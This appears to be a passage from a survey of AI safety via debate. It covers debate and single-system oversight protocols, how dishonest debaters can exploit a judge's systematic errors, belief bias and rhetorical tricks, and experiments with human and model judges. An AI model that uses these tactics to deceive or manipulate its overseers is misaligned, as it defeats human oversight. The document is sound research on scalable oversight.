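| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
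| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

If Alice says 66, ten random checks will expose a false claim about 95% of the time, but if she says 50, Bob may have to check them all. If the limit is 4, Alice can use the first two arguments in the table but loses if she uses either of the others, even if she describes every paper accurately.

The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that allows this. With 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block includes at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

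Bob then picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which ones they are. Li and colleagues also show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, measured at the correct answers, is at most ρ.

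Errors become harder to catch as the debate gets deeper, because Bob has to pick a false sub-claim at every level. Over *d* levels, his chance of success is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With three levels and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 64, so it would take about 190 debates to catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, there would be 99³, or 970,299, claims to check at the bottom of the tree.

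A developer can raise the limit ρ to accept more fragile arguments, but must then run more debates to check them. If the limit equals the number of sub-claims, Alice can use any argument, and the protocol has no advantage over checking everything.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. If Alice's claim is true and she has a suitable argument, she wins every debate by giving that argument, whatever Bob does. If her claim is false, Bob can follow the rules and, over enough debates, catch her with overwhelming probability, whatever she does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays.

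The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, while the earlier one allows Alice to be wrong on a small fraction of questions. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they report no training experiment. The training signal may still be weak, because in the example with three levels Alice can win up to 63 out of 64 debates with a false claim. A developer would therefore have to run many debates per question or train on a very small difference in reward.

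No protocol that relies only on answers from human judgment can do much better. Li and colleagues prove that if every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need a number of answers proportional to ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. To be right 95% of the time with ρ = 4 and three levels, they need at least 58 answers, even if they can see the whole tree of sub-claims from the start. This count includes Bob's predictions of human answers as well as real ones, so it limits how much computing power a protocol can save, but the judge might have to ask fewer people.

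To get past this limit, a protocol would need another source of information. Li and colleagues suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol ignores. A protocol could also use knowledge of how human judgment works, but they doubt anyone could do the equivalent of reading its code.

### How little the judge has to read

A separate result concerns only human time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the question or the debate, that the judge must inspect to decide correctly.

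For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to inspect is at most proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. If the answer can depend on every bit of the question, the judge has to inspect at least log *n* bits, which is 20 for a question of a million bits.

The debaters keep the number this low by taking over most of the judge's reasoning. After the original debate, Alice writes out how the judge would work through it to reach a verdict, and Bob can challenge a single step of that reasoning. Letting the judge choose bits at random makes little difference.

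This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it shows how little a judge may need to read but not whether the honest side would have enough computing power to take part. It also counts every bit the judge reads equally, even though some bits are harder to judge than others.

### Checking a single system

Guan, Kalai and colleagues object in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) that debate needs one of two powerful systems to argue for the truth. Supporters of debate hope that the reward will produce such a system, but developers may not know whether it has. Guan and colleagues build on work by Chen, Kalai and Xi, who showed earlier in 2026 that a judge can check some calculations by questioning a single untrusted system.

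The method requires the developer to control the machine that runs the AI. The developer saves the AI's state after it has done a calculation, asks about one step, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The AI can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question. This safeguard fails if the AI can store information outside the saved state.

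The calculation must also be robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers can't change the result. A false result then requires many wrong answers, so the judge can find a wrong one by checking a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. In a test with a handwritten-digit classifier as the oracle, the judge typically consulted it about 76 times, even when the full calculation consulted it 67 million times.

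Li and colleagues note that this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity at a single split, so fragile arguments are a problem here too. The approaches otherwise suit different problems. In the single-system method, the judge needs the whole calculation laid out at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go.

### True claims that the rules reject

Barnes objected in the online discussion that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. She wrote that developers could always have protected themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that it is hard to do this without also ignoring honest arguments that look the same. When asked which claims might lack a stable argument, she mentioned proofs in which every step has to be correct.

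Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested a test case in which the debaters can see a proof in a textbook, the judge can't, and they debate whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which one the textbook uses. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for such a judgment would look like. He proposed using questions like this to measure how often debaters can find stable arguments, because good research advice depends on the same kind of taste.

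An AI may also know things without having an argument for them that people can follow. One example, which Barnes credits to Christiano, is a system that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. She thought such cases might be rare, and conceded that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

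Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol excludes some true claims but defend the restriction. They argue that human judgments are imprecise, so people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many of them being exactly right. Alice also needs only one stable argument, and training rewards her for finding it. Every step of a mathematical proof must be right, so they suggest that debaters could write proofs for a computer to check and use debate only for claims that rest on evidence.

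This reply is convincing for claims supported by many separate studies, but it doesn't help with the textbook question, where the honest debater's evidence may come down to a single intuition. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, by a form of majority vote. They say their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. A judge may also be unable to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a self-described outsider to the field, discusses this problem, which the protocol's designers had already listed as open.

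Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where the debaters understand the subject well enough to find the flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so a long proof needn't be suspicious even though one error would invalidate it. None of the protocols in the table below can identify such cases.

| Protocol | What the honest side needs | What the theorems guarantee | What the rules exclude |
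|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | The honest side can win on any PSPACE problem | Nothing in PSPACE, but real debaters can't always carry out the winning strategy |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | About *T* log *T* steps and accurate predictions of human answers | The honest side beats an opponent of any power, or wins at least 3/5 of the time if human answers vary | Arguments too long to write out in steps that a person can judge |
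| Prover-estimator debate (2025, revised 2026) | For Alice, a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer; for Bob, similar knowledge and somewhat more computing power | Alice is right on almost all questions in every Stackelberg equilibrium that she leads | True claims that have only fragile arguments |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate (2026) | For Alice, the same as above; for Bob, an understanding of the argument's structure and enough repeated debates | Honesty is a dominant strategy on each question | True claims whose arguments are all more sensitive than the limit ρ |
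| Rewinding a single system (2026) | A robust calculation and a system that the developer can rewind | A false answer passes at most 1/3 of the time per run, with no honest opponent needed | Calculations that a few wrong answers can overturn |

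## Can the judge be persuaded of the wrong answer?

Most of the proofs in the previous section assume that the judge's final answer is correct or, at most, varies at random. Their guarantees don't hold if the judge is consistently wrong about something.

Suppose a judge is very good at recognising primes but believes that 91, which is 7 times 13, is prime. There are 31 primes from 0 to 127, and Alice claims there are 32. Each time she splits the range, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Her count for the other half is correct, so Bob has to dispute the half with 91 in it. After seven halvings they are arguing about 91 itself, and the judge sides with Alice. Alice can win every debate this way, even though the judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers (99.2%).

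If the judge has no fixed misconceptions but makes a mistake at random 1% of the time, Alice wins 1% of debates, wherever she hides the extra prime. If three such judges check the last number independently and the majority decides, she wins about 0.03%. The majority vote doesn't help if all three judges believe that 91 is prime.

A debater with access to a judge can find these weak spots by searching. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered over many pairs of digits, but successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. Training can have the same effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems using their own judgments instead of the correct answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than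 You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do research, optimisation likewise leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Kovařík and Carey compare a judge's weak spot to a bug in a program. They add that a debater might try to bribe or threaten the judge, which could work even if the debater can't follow through, as long as the judge believes it can.

### Belief bias

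Irving and colleagues worried most about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his argument may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

Their complexity argument implies a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate. They didn't know whether people are above it. Something like this threshold appears with AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on their baselines when the weak judge was capable enough.

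If people turn out to be below the threshold, Irving and his co-authors suggest five remedies:

- Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
- Give better judges more weight. Developers could identify them by comparing their verdicts with majority verdicts, or with separate tests. Psychologists have partly predicted belief bias from people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Change the instructions or the setting. People can score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them towards what is known instead of what they believe. Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes belief bias worse.
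- Find out which questions people judge badly, and don't rely on their verdicts there.
- Teach people to judge better, or let them practise.

Strong debaters would also try to change the judge's beliefs. Irving and his co-authors thought this would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

Giving people more time and sources doesn't necessarily reduce the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, an older model got 75% of questions right alone, while people who talked to it got 69%. Those who also read a short argument for each option got 73%. Neither experiment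 tested a debate with several turns, but a judge who knows that an AI is usually right may defer to it in a debate too.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried to design rules that tolerate a judge's systematic errors. Their 2025 post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. (The developer would have to deal separately with any errors whose location is known.)

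In their protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes.

In the prime example, a limit of 1% lets Bob overrule the judge on one number out of 128. An honest Bob chooses 91, and Alice loses with her false count. But if Alice correctly says there are 31 primes, a dishonest Bob can declare that 97 isn't prime, and she loses too. She would be safe if she claimed only that there are at least 25, because changing one answer can't make that false.

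In general, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. The protocol therefore rejects true claims that have only fragile arguments, as prover-estimator debate does. The researchers weren't sure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

Bob's set of questions would usually be too large to write down, so the researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, and asking the copy whether to overrule each answer. The system resets the copy after every question and tests it on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the researchers didn't completely solve this problem.

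They also point out that "1% of questions" is ambiguous. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate into that 1%. Developers can see which questions debates end on, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well, and they may have no independent way to check.

A reader asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the correct answers. The replier said that teams of experts with more time could answer some questions better, which would give a rough estimate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. The replier admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it sets the limit by what keeps the system useful instead of what is safe.

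Another objection was that the questions relevant to a narrow debate may be a tiny fraction of all the questions people could be asked. If Bob can choose which answers to overrule after hearing the topic, he could overrule every relevant one, and Alice could never prove anything.

### What a jury can and can't fix

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata revived the idea of using several judges. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. The jurors need to differ because a majority vote preserves any error that most of them share, however large the jury is.

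Suppose each juror is always wrong about the same 10 claims out of 100, and each juror's 10 are independent of the others'. With one juror, Alice can win by lying on 10 claims. With three jurors and a majority vote, she needs a claim that at least two of them get wrong, and on average there are about 3. With eleven jurors, she needs a claim that at least six get wrong, and there probably isn't one.

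But if a debater can steer the argument towards any of a million claims, about 300 of them would fool a majority of even eleven independent jurors. Voudouris and his co-authors stress this worst case, where the result depends on whether the debaters can reach any claim that fools the jury, not on how often the jury is right on average. Real jurors' errors also overlap, because people learn the same misconceptions at school and AI models learn from similar data.

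### How 507 people judged debates about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can overcome a judge's prior beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

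Carro and colleagues first recorded what each judge believed about the general topic, so that about half the judges in each group started with a false belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Each judge chose between two statements, read the debate, then chose again. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed.

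Some participants instead judged a consultancy, in which they could question the model acting as consultant. Others read a debate and then discussed it with people or with two AI models. The table shows how often people were right before and after reading a debate or questioning the consultant. The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons, and values below .05 count as statistically significant.

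| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

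Debate helped single judges and consultancy didn't, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged alone after a debate, and that 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. With so few people, the margin of error around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. These judges also started below 50%, so if the debate had only made them doubt their false beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen by about nine points, more than half of the observed gain. The final difference of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

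Carro and colleagues tested whether judges had learned something more general by asking another group about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before, but this difference was not significant.

The best results came from voting, in which the researchers combined the verdicts of people who had already judged debates alone or before a discussion. If three independent people are each right with probability *p*, a majority of them is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). For the single judges in the table, this would raise accuracy after the debate from 57.6% to 61%, but would lower accuracy before the debate from 41.3% to 37%. Voting therefore amplifies the judges' existing leanings, so it helps only if debate has first made most of them right. Discussion after the debate barely changed the accuracy of human groups, which went from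 63.0% to 62.2%.

Judges' confidence was also a useful signal. In the single-judge and human-discussion groups, 61.3% of the human judgments made after a debate were correct. This rose to 75% when the judge reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, which would be a version of Irving and colleagues' fourth remedy. However, a quarter of them were wrong in this experiment, and a debater trained on verdicts filtered this way would have an incentive to make judges overconfident.

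### AI judges with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models as judges, and made over 75,000 judgments in total. In some runs the model used whatever it already knew. In others the researchers instructed it to hold a belief about the topic, which was false half the time. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change:

| Judge | Accuracy with no assigned belief | Accuracy with assigned beliefs |
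|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Persuasive arguments on both sides seem to have led it away from correct beliefs.

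The averages combine opposite effects in some models. When GPT-5.2 had been told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debate, even though it had heard the truth defended. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% in the same situation. Some of this may not be belief bias, because the models were told both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. The models had probably also seen the relevant facts in training, so debate could help little when they had no assigned belief.

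Juries of AI models show why diversity matters. After a debate, panels of three or seven judges discussed the question among themselves. In some panels every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In others the judges were different models with different invented backgrounds. The researchers then counted how often a judge in the minority changed its answer:

| Panel | Correct minority judge gives in | Wrong minority judge is corrected |
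|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with the wrong answer resisted the majority better than judges with the right one. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is indirect, because the judges were copies of a model discussing their assigned beliefs, not debaters competing to win. The contrast between uniform and diverse panels was statistically clear with seven judges (p < .001) but not with three (p = .21). The diverse panels also had both different models and invented backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

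Discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while forcing uniform three-judge panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference in any protocol. This fits Voudouris and his co-authors' prediction that a larger jury won't correct an error its members share.

Salman Rahman and colleagues had taken a similar approach in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), comparing debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. They recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs as judges. People usually have stronger opinions about COVID-19 than about obscure technology, so this was in one way a harder test. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy there too, but the human gains were smaller, partly because the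 judges started out more accurate. AI judges with assigned personas did better than both people and AI judges without personas. In the later experiment, AI judges with assigned beliefs were only about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues suspect that the assigned beliefs overrode the models' knowledge to different degrees in the two studies.

### Do rhetorical tricks favour the liar?

Neither study of prior beliefs deliberately gave one debater a rhetorical advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did so in debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks:

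- *anchoring*, or exploiting the weight that people give to what they hear first
- logical fallacies, such as presenting two options as though there were no others
- unnecessary technical jargon
- extra length.

Each of 369 people read a single debate, with or without a trick, and received a bonus if they named the culprit. The tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

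Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the trick and moved none away. The measured effect may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. It could also understate what a debater could achieve by training against human judges, because nobody optimised these tricks on people.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. But they used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so the culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the accuser went first.

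A trick can help an honest debater as much as a dishonest one, and Liu and colleagues tested each trick on both sides. In training by self-play, both debaters would learn the same tricks, and the effects might roughly cancel out, which would leave the honest side with the better evidence. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although the stories where such evidence was decisive may also have been easier.

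The honest debater might also expose the tricks. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a trick were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). The order of the questions weakens this evidence, because people were asked about tricks after giving their verdict and may be quicker to see manipulation in a case they have already rejected.

An earlier experiment suggests that greater skill could help the honest side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters quoted from a text that the judge couldn't see. Most of the wrong verdicts in debates came from mistakes that a better debater could have avoided, mainly the debater with the correct answer choosing bad quotations.

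A dishonest debater has more choices than an honest one. There is often one true answer and many false ones, so it can pick the falsehood that best fits the judge's beliefs. It can also use any argument available to an honest debater, as well as arguments it knows to be bad. If only the dishonest debater uses fallacies, the honest side has none to offset their effect on the judge. If the honest debater uses them too, the judge may reach the right answer while training rewards manipulation.

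An honest debater, however skilled, can also lose when the judge fails to follow a correct refutation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the AI judge chose the wrong answer. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of the mistakes. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this.

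The same researchers studied 12 wrong verdicts on questions about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge towards an incomplete part of the question. Only two of the mistakes came from obviously poor debating by the honest side.

Which side gains more from persuasive skill therefore depends on the judge's mistake. A more skilful honest debater can supply a missing fact or replace a bad quotation, but if the judge holds a false belief that no argument will shift, extra skill mainly helps the liar find it. The experiments with people haven't tested a debater that searches for such beliefs. Carro and colleagues assigned the statements and hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters, and Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tricks to use.

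## Does the correct side win in tests with people and language models?

Most tests of debate in ordinary language follow the pattern of the 2018 digit game, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers below trained debaters on the judge's verdicts in only one experiment, which used self-play. The other tests can show whether a judge benefits from hearing both sides, but not what debaters would learn from being rewarded for winning.

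Many of these tests use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who read the whole story can usually answer the questions, but people who skim it for a minute often can't. A judge with little or no access to the story represents a person supervising a system that knows more than they do.

### Arguments that didn't help readers

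The first tests found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers to questions about stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story in that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

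About half the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers found most tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. On the other questions, the excerpts also helped, and adding the arguments didn't help further.

The writers had worked separately, so none of them responded to another's argument. Parrish and her co-authors suspected that judges also needed to see the arguments rebutted. They tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which new writers rebutted the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain.

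| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The differences weren't statistically significant. They almost vanished when the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Two people who graded a sample of the arguments rated those for the correct answers higher, so the correct side had the better case, but reading it didn't help the judges get more questions right.

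### Hiding the story from the judge

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges could not read the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, both debated and judged. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. Consultants had twice as much space.

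Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous.

Debates revealed less of the story to the judge than consultancies did, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8%, so showing more of the story doesn't explain their success. A dishonest consultant could quote the passages that suited the wrong answer and leave out those that refuted it, and this worked 40% of the time. In a debate, the opponent had a reason to quote the missing passages.

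When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the benefit disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. This was partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar, which left an opponent little to correct. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. GPT-4 also debated badly, which made it less useful as an opponent. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

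The result with people is encouraging but not very secure. Michael and colleagues added the consultancies partway through the study, and the mix of participants changed over the months. They also note that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked. The honest side's mistakes were easier for the researchers to see, and in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

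### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. The debaters argued for three rounds in at most 150 words per turn, and software again marked genuine quotations. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which couldn't see the story, then picked the version most likely to convince a judge. In the main comparison the debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 16 versions:

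| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%.

The researchers then ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins, with a 400-point lead corresponding to about 91% of the time. Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, higher-rated models led to more accurate verdicts.

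Arguments were selected only for persuasiveness, without using the correct answers, and in debates this favoured the truth. In consultancies, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also suggests that truth has little advantage without an opponent. It reports that models talking to people who were unsure of an answer argued as persuasively for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only with people who were already confident of the truth.

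However, much of the judges' accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates came from the genuine quotations. Judges were less accurate than in normal debates when they saw only the arguments, and more accurate when they saw only the quotations. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Without quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and a judge who hadn't read the story couldn't tell.

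The models' developers had already trained them to be honest, which may also have helped the correct side. The models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers and adjusted the instructions to reduce this, but some of the correct side's advantage may still come from the honesty training. A model without that training might do better with a false answer.

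### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to imitate a gap in ability, but debate is meant to help supervise very capable systems, and their supervisor might have every relevant document and still not understand the answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, therefore included tasks of both kinds. In three of its nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models took turns as judge.

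Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. A harder test is whether it beats the judge's own unaided answer:

| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against no help, everything visible (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = .1) |
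| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On questions with images, the difference was not significant either (p = .11). On tasks with articles, giving the judge the article worked better than debate for every judge, including the weakest.

The DeepMind researchers think that Gemma was too weak to learn from the debates and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. The two judges of intermediate strength are the best stand-ins for people supervising a stronger system, and they gained little or nothing from debate when they could see everything the debaters could. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because developers train models to answer questions directly much more often than to judge debates.

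All five debaters in the DeepMind tournament did better when arguing for the correct answer, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill when the judge could see everything, and more skilful debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments also raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's verdicts. Debaters can therefore get better at winning without helping the judge much more, even if neither side is deliberately exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

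### Hidden evidence and the length of debates

The tests disagree partly because their judges start with different evidence. In the experiments by Parrish and her co-authors, judges could search the story, and the comparison group already had well-chosen excerpts. The experiments measured what the arguments added to this evidence, and they added nothing. Judges who can't see the story start with no evidence, so the measured effect of debate includes the effect of the quotations as well as the arguments. This fits the finding that quotations worked better without arguments.

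Delivering evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted more of the story than their debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. The difference there came from who chose the quotations. When the text is hidden from the judge, an opponent can easily help by revealing a passage that the other side would prefer to leave out. If the judge can already see everything, the opponent has to point out something the judge overlooked or misunderstood, and the judge must be able to follow the explanation.

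The length of the debates may also explain some of the difference between the experiments with people. In the experiment by Parrish and her co-authors, judges read one or two turns and could not choose how many. In the one by Michael and colleagues, judges could continue until they were satisfied, and a third of their mistakes in debates came from stopping after a single round or just after changing their minds. In those cases, nobody had a chance to correct the judge's final reasoning.

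With AI debaters, though, extra rounds haven't helped. In Khan and colleagues' tests, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became noticeably less accurate after the second. Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. The DeepMind team found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that even with trained debaters, judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

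This result fits poorly with the theory of debate, because the argument from complexity theory depends on long exchanges in which each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can check what remains. If only the opening statements affect the judge's accuracy, the experiments test only whether a judge can choose between two short cases. The DeepMind researchers call the result a mildly negative sign, but think that models trained to debate might make better use of the later rounds.

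### A fairer consultant

Debate beat consultancy in most of these tests, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. A developer who asks a model for advice doesn't normally tell it to defend a wrong answer. In a post called *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed a baseline in which the model chooses which answer to defend.

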